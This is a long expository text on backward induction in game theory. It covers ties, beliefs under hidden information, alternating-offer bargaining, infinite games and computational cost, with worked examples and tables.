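These are the only two subgame perfect equilibria in pure strategies, and people rarely play either in experiments. If Player 2 instead accepted a demand of 100 with probability *q*, that demand would earn Player 1 an average of 100*q*, so she would do better to demand 99 if *q* were below 0.99.

If Player 1 may demand any real number from 0 to 100, the only equilibrium left is the one in which she demands everything. If Player 2 rejected a demand of 100, Player 1 would want to demand the largest number below 100, which doesn't exist. Apt and Simon point out that if the rules also exclude demands of 0 and 100, there is no subgame perfect equilibrium.

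### What one tie-break can hide

The tie in the ultimatum game affects only one percent of the good, but a tie can matter much more. Osborne changes the entry game so that the incumbent does equally well by fighting and by accommodating. With the payoffs used above, a fight would then give (−1, 1). Both Nash equilibria are now subgame perfect, and the entrant can no longer use the incumbent's payoffs to predict whether the incumbent will fight. Osborne remarks that a newcomer would probably regard entry as risky, but a firm that had met hundreds of incumbents who all accommodated could reasonably enter.

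Littman, Ravi and colleagues (2012), in *An Efficient Optimal-Equilibrium Algorithm for Two-player Game Trees*, give an example with larger stakes. With the players renumbered so that Player 1 moves first, it looks like this:

```
Player 1 --- stop --- (4, 1000)
         |
         +-- pass --- Player 2 --- left ---- (3, 2)
                               |
                               +-- right --- (100, 2)
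```

Player 2 gets 2 from either move. If he would choose left, Player 1 should stop and take 4. If he would choose right, she should pass and get 100. A program that keeps only the first of two tied branches finds (4, 1000) if left is drawn first and (100, 2) if right is drawn first, so it always misses one of the two outcomes.

Breaking ties in favour of the larger total can miss the equilibrium with the highest total. Between left and right, this rule picks right, because 102 is more than 5. Player 1 then passes, and the search ends with a total of 102. The equilibrium with a total of 1,004 requires Player 2 to choose left, because Player 1 then does better by stopping than by passing.

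Player 2 would much rather Player 1 expected him to choose left, since he gets 1,000 if she stops. Choosing left wouldn't lower his payoff if she did pass, so subgame perfection allows this plan, though it rules out the incumbent's plan to fight.

He could also randomise, choosing left with probability *α*. Passing then gives Player 1 an average payoff of 3*α* + 100(1 − *α*), which is at least 4 when *α* is at most 96/97. Each such *α* gives a different equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Randomising can also raise the players' total payoff. In a longer game by Littman and colleagues, the two equilibria without randomisation give payoffs of (3, 1) and (3, 3), while one in which the players randomise at two ties gives (5, 2).

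Even if we set randomisation aside, finding every equilibrium means following each combination of tied moves separately. In an example by Osborne, Player 1 chooses C, D or E and Player 2 replies. After C he chooses between (3, 0) and (1, 0), and after D between (1, 1) and (2, 1), so he is indifferent both times. After E he prefers (1, 3) to (2, 2). His two ties give four combinations:

| Reply to C | Reply to D | Player 1 gets from C, D, E | Her best moves |
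|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 1) | 3, 1, 1 | C |
| (3, 0) | (2, 1) | 3, 2, 1 | C |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | C, D or E |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1, 2, 1 | D |

This small tree has six subgame perfect equilibria. Every further tie between two moves can double the number of combinations.

### Carrying back every possible outcome

If we only want to know how the game could end, we can carry back a set of outcomes instead of a list of strategies. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, gives an exact rule for pure strategies. Let *E*(*x*) be the set of all outcomes that some backward-induction solution produces from the point *x*. At an end point, *E*(*x*) contains just that end point. Where player *i* moves, we find the worst outcome for *i* in each branch's set and take the best of these worst outcomes as a threshold, *β*. We then keep every outcome, from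 any branch, that gives player *i* at least *β*:

- *β* = the maximum, over the points *y* one move after *x*, of the minimum of *pᵢ*(*z*) over the outcomes *z* in *E*(*y*).
- *E*(*x*) = all outcomes *z* in any of the sets *E*(*y*) with *pᵢ*(*z*) ≥ *β*.

A game by Le Roux shows a single step. Player 1 goes left or right, and Player 2, who gets 0 whatever happens, then decides Player 1's payoff. After left he can give her 0 or 5, and after right 1, 2 or 3. Her worst payoff is 0 after left and 1 after right, so *β* is 1, and we discard only the 0. She would never go left if she expected 0 there, because right gives her at least 1. The other four outcomes remain. The 1 is kept because Player 2 might answer left with 0 and right with 1, and she would then go right.

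The same reasoning proves the rule in general. In any solution, the moving player does at least as well as she would in every other branch, and each branch gives her at least its worst outcome, so she cannot get less than *β*. Conversely, an outcome that gives her *β* or more is possible if play after each of her other moves would follow the solution that is worst for her. None of those moves would then give her more than *β*, so the move leading to the outcome is a best choice.

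Littman and colleagues had already used an equivalent test in two-player trees with two branches at each point, and also kept the mixtures that randomisation makes possible.

Seven applies the rule to a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue, for up to five decisions. Player 2 moves first, third and fifth. If everyone continues, the payoffs are (3, 3). We work from the fifth decision back to the first:

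| Decision | Who chooses | Payoffs from stopping | Possible outcomes after continuing | *β* | Outcomes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | Player 2 | (0, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 | (0, 3), (3, 3) |
| Fourth | Player 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 3), (3, 3) | 2 | (2, 1), (3, 3) |
| Third | Player 2 | (3, 2) | (2, 1), (3, 3) | 2 | (3, 2), (3, 3) |
| Second | Player 1 | (2.5, 0) | (3, 2), (3, 3) | 3 | (3, 2), (3, 3) |
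| First | Player 2 | 0.5 for Player 2 | (3, 2), (3, 3) | 2 | (3, 2), (3, 3) |

The only tie is at the fifth decision, and it affects two earlier ones. If Player 2 would stop there, Player 1 should stop at the fourth decision to get 2 instead of 0. Player 2 should then stop at the third to get 2 instead of 1, and the game ends with payoffs (3, 2). If Player 2 would continue at the fifth decision, both players should continue at every decision, and the game ends with payoffs (3, 3).

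### Ties that come from not knowing what others want

A program for a game with three or more players often can't determine which of two outcomes an opponent prefers. *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006) describes a tree in which one opening move gives Player 1 a payoff of 3 and another gives her 6 or 1, depending on how an indifferent Player 2 replies. The usual program breaks the tie in favour of the first branch it examines, here the one worth 6, so it recommends the risky move without reporting that Player 1 could get only 1.

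Assuming more about the opponents is one way to reduce ties. Sturtevant and Bowling tested the effect of a wrong assumption in a three-player version of the card game Spades with all the cards visible. Players bid on how many rounds of cards, called tricks, they will win, and lose points if they take too many extra tricks over time. One program tried to avoid extra tricks, while its opponents tried to win as many tricks as possible. It won 59% of games when it assumed the correct aim for its opponents, but 44% against the same opponents when it assumed that they were also avoiding extra tricks. Equally strong programs would each have won half.

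Their own method, soft-maxⁿ, assumes less and carries back sets of outcomes. It discards a branch only if every outcome in it is worse for the moving player than every outcome in some other branch. The resulting sets contain every pure equilibrium outcome but can contain many others. In Seven's game this rule would discard nothing, so all six end points would remain at the opening, whereas the threshold leaves two.

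### Choosing cautiously

A player can know the exact set of outcomes and still not know which move to choose. In Le Roux's game, she might get 5 by going left, but only going right guarantees her at least 1. A cautious player compares the worst outcome that could follow each move, so her choice depends on which later moves she considers possible.

Guarding against every legal move, as paranoid search does, would be too pessimistic, because the later players are pursuing their own payoffs. Seven therefore defines three rules that restrict the later moves a player considers:

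- **Actionwise caution.** The player allows for any later move that belongs to some backward-induction solution of the subgame starting there, and for any combination of such moves.
- **Recursive caution.** She also allows for any later move that this cautious rule itself recommends, even if no backward-induction solution contains it.
- **Recursive-consistent caution.** She allows only for later moves that the same cautious rule recommends.

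In the stop-or-continue game, they give different advice:

| Decision | Who chooses | Moves in some solution from there | Actionwise | Recursive | Recursive-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | Player 2 | Stop or continue | Either | Either | Either |
| Fourth | Player 1 | Stop or continue | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Third | Player 2 | Stop or continue | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Second | Player 1 | Continue | Stop | Stop | Continue |
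| First | Player 2 | Continue | Continue | Stop | Continue |

At the second decision, Player 1 continues in every backward-induction solution, because continuing gives her 3 and stopping gives her 2.5. Under actionwise caution she stops, because she fears that both players will continue until the fifth decision and that Player 2 will then stop, leaving her with 0. Each of those moves belongs to some solution, but no solution contains them all, since she continues at the fourth decision only if she expects Player 2 to continue at the fifth. She is partly guarding against her own later move, even though she would stop at the fourth decision under the same rule.

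Under recursive caution, the problem also affects the first decision. Player 2 now has to allow for Player 1 stopping at the second decision, which would leave Player 2 with 0, so he takes his 0.5 at once.

Seven proves that only recursive-consistent caution always leads to backward-induction outcomes. The proof works backward from the end of the game. Suppose that every outcome the rule allows after each move is a backward-induction outcome of the subgame that follows. The rule recommends the move with the best worst case, so any outcome it allows after that move is at least as good for the player as the worst outcome it allows after each alternative. If we assume that each alternative would lead to its worst allowed outcome, the recommended move is a best choice, and together these moves form a backward-induction solution.

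The rule protects a player only if the others follow it too. Player 1 continues at the second decision because she expects Player 2 to stop at the third, which would give her 3. If he continues instead, hoping to get 3 himself, she stops at the fourth and gets 2, less than the 2.5 she could have had by stopping at the second.

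## Simultaneous moves, hidden information and games without a last move

In its simple form, backward induction requires that players move one at a time, that everyone sees all earlier moves, and that every play of the game ends. If one of these conditions fails, we can often still reason backward, but we can no longer just pick the best branch at each decision point.

### When players move at the same time

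Suppose Player 1 can stop at once, which gives both players 2, or continue. If she continues, the two players choose A or B at the same moment:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Each player's best choice depends on the other's, so we can't settle one before the other. Instead, we treat the whole table as one final subgame and replace it with the payoffs of one of its three Nash equilibria. In one of these equilibria, Player 1 chooses A with probability 3/4 and Player 2 chooses A with probability 1/4, which makes each player indifferent between A and B.

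| Equilibrium after continuing | Its payoffs | Player 1's first move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | (3, 1) | Continue | (3, 1) |
| Both choose B | (1, 3) | Stop | (2, 2) |
| Both randomise | (0.75, 0.75) | Stop | (2, 2) |

Each row gives a subgame perfect equilibrium. Player 1's first move depends on which equilibrium she expects, and she can't tell from her payoffs alone which one to expect.

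Player 2 might try to infer player 1's next choice from her first move. By continuing, she gave up a guaranteed payoff of 2, and she can do better only if both choose A, so he should choose A. Game theorists call this forward induction. Backward induction doesn't use this argument because it solves the final subgame without regard to why the players are in it.

Game theorists used the generalised procedure for half a century before anyone proved that it works for such a wide class of games. Kamiński (2019), in *Generalized Backward Induction*, calls it a "folk algorithm" and says it needs a proof because a subgame perfect equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium in the final subgame and in the original game. Backward induction instead looks for equilibria in the final subgame and in a shortened game, where a list of payoffs replaces that subgame. Kamiński proves that a set of strategies is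 a subgame perfect equilibrium of the original game exactly when the part inside the subgame is subgame perfect there and the rest is subgame perfect in the shortened game. If we repeat this replacement and try every equilibrium of every subgame, we find all the subgame perfect equilibria.

His proof also corrects a textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, which says to replace a subgame with the payoffs of one of its Nash equilibria. That equilibrium must be subgame perfect, which matters when the subgame contains smaller subgames. Suppose the incumbent can sell its business for 1.5 before the entry game of the previous section. If we replaced the entry game with (0, 2), the payoffs of the Nash equilibrium that rests on the threat to fight, the incumbent would keep the business. The only subgame perfect payoffs are (1, 1), so it should sell.

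The theorem covers games with infinitely many moves or rounds. It also covers strategies that randomise, as long as players choose among finitely many moves each time and randomise only finitely often along any course of play. We can remove many separate subgames in one step, which helps even in ordinary games that are too large to draw. In one of Kamiński's examples, Alice picks a whole number from 1 to 10, then Bob and Alice take turns picking a number 1 to 10 higher than the last, and whoever reaches 100 wins. Play can reach the number 10 alone in 512 ways. But whoever moves after a number from 90 to 99 can win at once, so we can settle all those positions together. Whoever picks 89 therefore wins, and by the same reasoning so does whoever picks 78, 67 and so on down to 1, so Alice should open with 1.

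The procedure often finds too many equilibria. Suppose Alice and Bob play two rounds. In each round they choose left or right at the same time, and each gets 1 if they match. A single round has three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or both toss a fair coin. The first round has four possible outcomes, and any of the three equilibria can follow each one, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Each combination leaves three equilibria in the first round, so the procedure finds 243 for the whole game.

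Kamiński also analyses a trial in the Roman Senate, where one group of senators wanted to acquit a freedman, another to banish him and a third to execute him. Any two groups formed a majority. The usual procedure was to vote first on execution and then, if the Senate rejected it, on banishment or acquittal. If all three groups vote the same way, no group can change the result alone, so even a unanimous vote for something two groups dislike is an equilibrium. Kamiński removes such cases by excluding, at each stage, any vote that never helps a group and sometimes hurts it. The only remaining equilibrium ends in banishment. In the actual trial, Pliny the Younger persuaded the senators to vote on all three options at once instead.

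If a game has no subgame smaller than itself, the procedure doesn't help because there is nothing to remove. Hidden information often prevents a game from having smaller subgames.

### When a player cannot see an earlier move

In the next game, Player 1 secretly places a coin heads up or tails up, and Player 2 guesses which. The numbers are what she pays him.

```
Player 1 --- heads --- Player 2 --- guesses heads --- 2
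         |                      +-- guesses tails --- 0
         |
         +-- tails --- Player 2 --- guesses heads --- 0
                                +-- guesses tails --- 1
```

If we solved each of Player 2's decision points separately, he would guess correctly at both. Player 1 would then lose 2 by choosing heads and 1 by choosing tails, so we would advise her to choose tails.

But Player 2 can't guess heads at one point and tails at the other, because he doesn't know which one he is at. The two points form an information set, a group of decision points that a player can't tell apart, and he must choose the same way at every point in it. If Player 1 chooses heads with probability *p*, Player 2 earns 2*p* on average by guessing heads and 1 − *p* by guessing tails. Player 1 does best by making these equal, which happens at *p* = 1/3. She then pays an average of only 2/3 whatever he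 guesses.

Player 2's turn therefore has no fixed continuation value to copy back. It is worth 1 to him if she always chooses tails, 2/3 if *p* = 1/3, and 2 if she always chooses heads. We need the earlier strategy to find the value of the later part of the game, but that strategy is what we were trying to find.

### Adding beliefs to strategies

A subgame can't contain only part of an information set, so the coin game has no subgame except itself. In such games subgame perfection requires no more than Nash equilibrium, and empty threats can return. Suppose an entrant can enter a market on a small or a large scale, and the incumbent sees that it has entered but not on what scale:

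```
Entrant --- stay out ------ (0, 2)
        |
        +-- enter small --- Incumbent --- fight --------- (-2, 1)
        |                             +-- accommodate --- (1, 0)
        |
        +-- enter large --- Incumbent --- fight --------- (-1, -1)
                                      +-- accommodate --- (2, 1)
```

The incumbent prefers to fight a small entrant and accommodate a large one. If it believes the entrant is small with probability *b*, fighting earns it *b* − (1 − *b*) = 2*b* − 1 on average and accommodating earns it 1 − *b*. It should fight if *b* is above 2/3 and accommodate if below.

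A solution to such a game therefore lists beliefs as well as strategies. A belief gives the probability of each decision point in an information set. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, set out three requirements:

- **Sequential rationality.** At every information set, the player's strategy gives the highest expected payoff from there on, given the player's beliefs and the others' strategies.
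- **Bayes' rule.** If play can reach an information set, the belief in each point is the probability of reaching that point divided by the probability of reaching the set. If the entrant enters small with probability 0.2 and large with probability 0.6, the incumbent must believe that an entrant is small with probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.
- **Consistency.** Beliefs must also fit the strategies at information sets that play never reaches, where Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

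The first requirement rules out some empty threats that subgame perfection allows. For example, if fighting were worse for the incumbent against both kinds of entrant, no belief about the entrant could justify fighting.

Game theorists disagree about how to state the third requirement. David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed one version in 1982 as part of their definition of sequential equilibrium. We give every move a positive probability, so that play can reach every information set and Bayes' rule gives the beliefs at each one. We then let the probabilities of the moves outside the equilibrium shrink to zero. The equilibrium beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs calculated as those probabilities shrink.

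Konicki and colleagues find this condition unintuitive and hard to check. They use the economist Giacomo Bonanno's version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires ranking all points in the tree by plausibility. Plausibility stays the same after a move that the strategies use and falls after any other move by a player. Within an information set, a player gives positive probability only to the most plausible points. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

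Both conditions limit what players can believe after an unexpected move. Suppose an entrant plans to stay out, an incumbent plans to accommodate any entry, and a supplier observes entry but not the incumbent's reply. If the entrant enters anyway, Bayes' rule alone allows the supplier to believe anything about that reply. Under either condition, the supplier must believe that the incumbent accommodated, because the entrant's deviation is no reason to think the incumbent deviated too.

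Neither sequential equilibrium nor Bonanno's version settles the entry game above. In one equilibrium the entrant enters large, and the incumbent believes this and accommodates. In another the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight, believing any entrant to be small. That belief is odd, since entering large always earns the entrant 1 more than entering small. Sequential equilibrium still permits it, because we may assume that the entrant is far more likely to enter small by mistake than large. Bonanno's version also permits it, because we can rank small entry as more plausible.

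### Computing with hidden information

Beliefs depend on earlier strategies, and the best earlier moves depend on later replies, which depend on beliefs. A single backward pass can't resolve this circular dependence, so the method of Konicki and colleagues uses many rounds of calculation. It starts with equal probabilities for all moves and equal beliefs in all points. In each round, it calculates how much better each move would have done, given the current beliefs, and gives more probability to moves that would have done well. It then recalculates the beliefs. After the last round, it averages the strategies from all rounds. The method adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for games such as poker.

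Konicki and colleagues prove that their method converges in two-player zero-sum games. They also tested it on about 2,000 simplified versions of a card game in which the players' interests were not strictly opposed. After 5,000 rounds, the most a player could gain by changing one move was less than 0.01 on average, in games with payoffs of around 10. The method took longer than the ordinary one, which ignores beliefs, but the times were of the same order of magnitude.

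In zero-sum games, we can also restore the recursion by treating the probability *p*, instead of the coin's position, as the state of the game. For each *p*, Player 2's turn is worth the larger of 2*p* and 1 − *p*. Player 1 then chooses the *p* that makes this value smallest, which is 1/3. The players still can't see the coin, but the person solving the game knows the strategies and can calculate *p* from them.

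In *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026) study games of this kind that last many rounds. The state, called the occupancy state, is a probability distribution over everything hidden, including what each player has privately seen and done. Its value is the equilibrium value of a one-round game whose payoffs are the immediate reward plus the value of the next occupancy state. This is still backward induction, but the information needed to describe the state grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

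Their own method avoids computing values for every possible state. It keeps one strategy for each player and follows the course of play that those strategies produce. At each state it reaches, it improves each player's choice, assuming the opponent will reply as harmfully as possible, and mixes the improvement into the old strategy.

They measured exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by replying perfectly. In a 50-round version of matching pennies, their method reached 0 in less than a third of the time that a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation took to reach 0.03. Two methods that estimate values across the space of states ran out of time. But in a 10-round game called Adversarial Tiger, one of those two methods did better, reaching 0.18 while theirs reached 0.24. Their proof of convergence also requires, among other conditions, enough exploration of the possible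 states.

### Bargaining without a last offer

Two players divide a sum of 1. Player 1 proposes a split, and Player 2 accepts or rejects it. If Player 2 rejects it, he makes the next proposal, and they continue to take turns. Both are impatient and value 1 in the next round as much as 0.9 now, so their discount factor, *δ*, is 0.9.

If the number of bargaining rounds is fixed, we can start from the last one. With one round, this is the ultimatum game with a perfectly divisible good, and Player 1 keeps everything. With two rounds, Player 2 would keep everything in the second, which is worth 0.9 to him in the first. Player 1 therefore offers him 0.9 and keeps 0.1. Player 2 is indifferent but accepts, as in the ultimatum game. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, shows that this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

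In the three-round game, a rejection leads to a two-round game that Player 2 opens. He would keep 0.1 there, worth 0.09 now, so Player 1 keeps 0.91. In general, the first proposer's share in a game of *n* rounds is *sₙ* = 1 − *δsₙ₋₁*:

| Number of rounds | First proposer's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 11 | 0.691 |
| 50 | 0.524 |
| 51 | 0.529 |

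In a short game, the player who would make the last offer has a large advantage. Each extra round delays that offer and reduces its value, and the first proposer's share approaches 1/(1 + *δ*) = 1/1.9, or about 0.526.

If the players can bargain forever, there is no last round to start from. Osborne points out that all subgames beginning with a proposal by Player 1 are identical, as are all those beginning with a proposal by Player 2. This suggests an equilibrium in which the proposer always asks for the same share *x*. The other player can wait a round and ask for *x* herself, so she accepts 1 − *x* only if it is at least *δx*. Setting the two equal gives *x* = 1/(1 + *δ*), which is also the limit of the first proposer's share in the finite games as the number of rounds grows.

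Every other subgame perfect equilibrium gives the proposer the same share. Let *M* be the most that a proposer gets in any such equilibrium and *m* the least. The responder can reject and get at least *m* one round later, so the proposer keeps at most 1 − *δm*. She gets at most *M* by waiting, so she accepts anything above *δM*, and the proposer keeps at least 1 − *δM*. The gap *M* − *m* is therefore at most *δ*(*M* − *m*). Since *δ* is less than 1, the gap must be zero.

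Ingolf Ståhl analysed this kind of bargaining in 1972, and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that the infinite game has a unique solution. If the players' discount factors differ, the first proposer gets (1 − *δ₂*)/(1 − *δ₁δ₂*), so each player's share grows with their own patience. With *δ₁* = 0.9 and *δ₂* = 0.8, Player 1's share rises to about 0.714.

Rubinstein's result requires that the money can be divided as finely as we like. In *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989) consider two people dividing 50,000 dollars, with one-minute rounds and a yearly interest rate of 10 percent. If the smallest unit is a cent, every division of the full amount is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium.

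Suppose Player 2 always insists on half. Player 1 could try to exploit his impatience by offering less, but she would have to offer at least one cent less. Waiting a minute for 25,000 dollars costs him only about half a cent in interest, so he would rather reject the offer and wait. If money were perfectly divisible, she could offer a quarter of a cent less than half, and he would accept.

The smallest unit of money also means that a long finite game no longer approximates an infinite one. If the number of these short rounds is fixed, whoever would make the last offer gets almost everything, however many rounds there are, but if there is no last round, any division is possible. Van Damme and colleagues conclude that Rubinstein's model is unbalanced because it includes tiny losses of interest but leaves out an equally tiny unit of money. They also doubt that real bargainers would respond to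 either.

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies a version of the bargaining game in which both players can publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the number of rounds grows and the cost shrinks to zero, the second mover's share approaches 1/(1 + *δ*), which is the first mover's share in the game without commitments.

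### Repeating a game for ever

Other infinite games can have many equilibria even when payoffs are perfectly divisible. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each player 1, and lone defection pays the defector 3. If both players choose at the same time, both defect in a single round, and backward induction predicts that they also defect in every round when the number of rounds is fixed.

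If the game repeats for ever with *δ* = 0.9, always defecting is still an equilibrium, worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to each player. But the players could also cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for ever. Cooperation is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to each player. A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, worth 3 + 9 = 12, so neither wants to defect. The threat is credible because defecting for ever is itself an equilibrium. The same plan works for any *δ* of at least 1/2.

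Backward induction can't be used to choose between these equilibria because the game has no last round to start from. As Kamiński points out, the rest of the game is always infinitely long, so finding the payoffs to put in its place is as hard as solving the whole game.

Rubinstein's bargainers can't reward or punish each other in this way, since nothing happens between offers except delay. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) have the players play another game whenever an offer is rejected, and their choices in that game determine their payoffs for the round. The bargaining can then have many subgame perfect equilibria.

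### Games without a first move

A game can also have a last move but no first one. *Games with infinite past* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan, 2025) studies games whose rounds are numbered …, −2, −1, 0. It suggests this model for interactions with a very long past or no clear beginning, such as the competition between Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Only finitely many moves remain after any position, so backward induction can assign a move to every position. However, there may be no complete sequence of play that follows those moves in every round.

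In one example, a single player chooses 0 or 1 in every round. Her payoff is a weighted average of her choices, with more weight on recent rounds, except that she gets nothing if she has chosen 1 in every round. She therefore wants exactly one 0, as early as possible. She should choose 0 if she has chosen only 1s so far, because a 0 lowers her payoff more in later rounds, and 1 once she has chosen a 0. Backward induction gives exactly this strategy.

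No infinite sequence of choices follows this rule. A sequence of only 1s breaks it in every round, since she should have chosen 0. If the sequence has a 0 in some round, the rule requires every earlier choice to have been a 1. But then she had also seen only 1s in the round before, and should have chosen 0 there. The strategy specifies a choice for every possible past, but no past could have resulted from following it throughout.

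Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore define an equilibrium as a set of strategies together with a course of play that follows them. This example has no equilibrium, because the player could always have done better by moving her single 0 one round earlier. They prove that an equilibrium exists if payoffs, and the rule that decides whose turn it is, vary continuously with the course of play. Roughly, this means that changes in the very distant past have little effect.

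Their proof searches through complete courses of play instead of using backward recursion. They construct the set of courses that are equilibrium play in the last round, then a smaller set that are equilibrium play in the last two rounds, and so on. Under their conditions, each set is nonempty and contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its courses, so at least one course of play belongs to all the sets.

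## What the recursion costs to compute

Backward induction would solve chess if anyone could finish the calculation. It looks at each point of the game tree only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. But a few pages of rules can define a tree with more points than the universe has atoms, so the running time can be enormous compared with the length of the rules.

### One pass through the tree

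If we already have the whole tree, the work is proportional to the number of points plus the number of branches (Szymanik, Meijering and Verbrugge, 2013, *Using intrinsic complexity of turn-taking games to predict participants' reaction times*). This is linear time, so a tree twice as large takes about twice as long.

Suppose a game lasts *d* turns, with *b* moves available at each. It has *b* possible positions after one turn, *b*² after two, and *bᵈ* end points.

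| Moves per turn, *b* | Turns, *d* | Decision points | End points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,111,111,111 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 35 | 4 | 44,136 | 1,500,625 |
| 35 | 100 | about 10¹⁵³ | about 10¹⁵⁴ |

The last row is a rough estimate for chess from the lecture slides *Adversarial search*, which compare it with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A computer that had checked a billion billion end points every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶.

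Memory is a much smaller problem. The program in the second section works depth-first, following each branch to its end before starting the next. It stores only the current line of play and, for each decision on that line, the best list of payoffs so far, so its memory use grows with *d* rather than *bᵈ*. This is enough to find the best opening move and the payoffs it leads to. If we also want every player's full strategy, we have to store a move for every decision point, and memory use grows as fast as the tree.

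The recursion still takes far less computation than comparing whole strategies in a table, as we did for the prisoner's dilemma. In the three-player game of the second section, the players have 2, 4 and 16 strategies, so the table would need 128 entries, while the tree has 8 end points. With ten players who each choose once between two moves, the tree has 1,024 end points and the table would have 2¹⁰²³ entries, or about 10³⁰⁸.

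Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in slides for their game theory course, note that no method improves on linear time for arbitrary games with perfect information. Suppose a program skips one end point. The game would end there if it gave every player an enormous payoff, and somewhere else if it gave everyone a terrible one, so the program has to check. Pruning, covered in the next section, avoids some of this work by using extra knowledge about the payoffs, for example that the players' interests are opposed.

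### When simulated players return only their moves

A program can easily do far more work than this, for example, if it models each player as a function that takes a position and returns a move without the resulting payoffs. To find out what her own move is worth, Player 1 then has to simulate all the later players in turn until the game ends, even though each of them has already simulated the players after them.

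In the three-player game, suppose Player 1 is considering L. She simulates Player 2, who considers two moves. For each move, he simulates Player 3, who looks at two end points, and then he looks at the one Player 3 picks. Player 2 returns "L" after six looks in total. Player 1 still doesn't know how the game ends, so she simulates Player 3 again, which takes two more looks, and then checks her own payoff. She has used nine looks on L and needs another nine for R, so the total is 18 for a tree with 8 end points.

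Let *C*(*k*) be the number of looks it takes to find a player's move when *k* turns remain:

- *C*(1) = *b*, because the last player compares *b* end points.
- *C*(*k*) = *b*(1 + *C*(1) + … + *C*(*k* − 1)), because for each of *b* moves we simulate every later player once and then look at the end point they reach.

Going from *k* to *k* + 1 turns adds *C*(*k*) to the sum inside the brackets, so *C*(*k* + 1) = *C*(*k*) + *bC*(*k*). Each extra turn multiplies the number of looks by *b* + 1 instead of *b*, so a game of *d* turns takes *b*(*b* + 1)ᵈ⁻¹ looks.

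| *b* | *d* | Looks if players return payoffs | Looks if players return only moves | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 39,366 | 38 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,324,522,934 | 2,217 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 23,579,476,910 | 2.4 |

The waste is worst in long games with few moves per turn.

Programmers use designs of this kind. *Finding optimal strategies in sequential games with the novel selection monad* (2021) describes selection functions, which take a list of options and return one of them. Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva applied them to sequential games in 2010 and proved that combining one selection function per turn in a certain way gives the play of a subgame perfect equilibrium. According to *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018), the theorem holds even if players choose by a rule other than highest payoff, and the programming language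 Haskell can express the combination directly. But a selection function returns only the chosen option, so a direct implementation repeats the later players' calculations unless it stores their results.

The simplest fix is to return the payoffs too, as the program in the second section does. The procedure in *Solving Perfect Information Games*, a textbook chapter, also returns the sequence of moves that leads to them.

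By contrast, solving the game again at each real turn adds little computation. With two moves per turn and ten turns, a program that starts afresh every time evaluates 1,024 end points on the first turn, 512 on the second, and so on, for a total of 2,046.

### Spreading the work over many processors

Different processors can solve separate branches at the same time, but decisions along a single line of play are harder to divide up because each one depends on the next.

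Szymanik (2013), in *Backward Induction Is PTIME-complete*, proved that finding the backward-induction outcome is among the hardest problems in PTIME, or P. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and we can translate every other problem in P into it with little computation. If many processors working together could solve a P-complete problem dramatically faster than one, they could do the same for every problem in P, and most computer scientists doubt that they can. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture makes the same point about another P-complete problem, predicting the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (2015) finds that a variant of backward induction,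 in which players see only part of the game and form beliefs about how much the others see, is also P-complete.

The difficulty arises when different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so that the game is a network of positions. If every line of play has its own branch, as in the trees drawn so far, many processors working at once can solve even a long chain of decisions faster. One processor takes the lower half of the chain and another takes the upper half. The result for the upper half depends on which end point comes up from below, so the second processor computes a result for each end point that could. Joining the halves then takes a single lookup. With repeated splitting, 1,000 decisions in a row need about ten rounds of joining instead of 1,000 separate steps.

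### Games described by short rules

Even perfect use of many processors wouldn't help much with chess, because the game tree is too large for any computer to search completely. Strass (2026), in *Playing Games*, notes that the rules of chess and go are short enough to write down, although their trees are too large to write out. For such games, we want to know how the amount of computation grows with the length of the rules.

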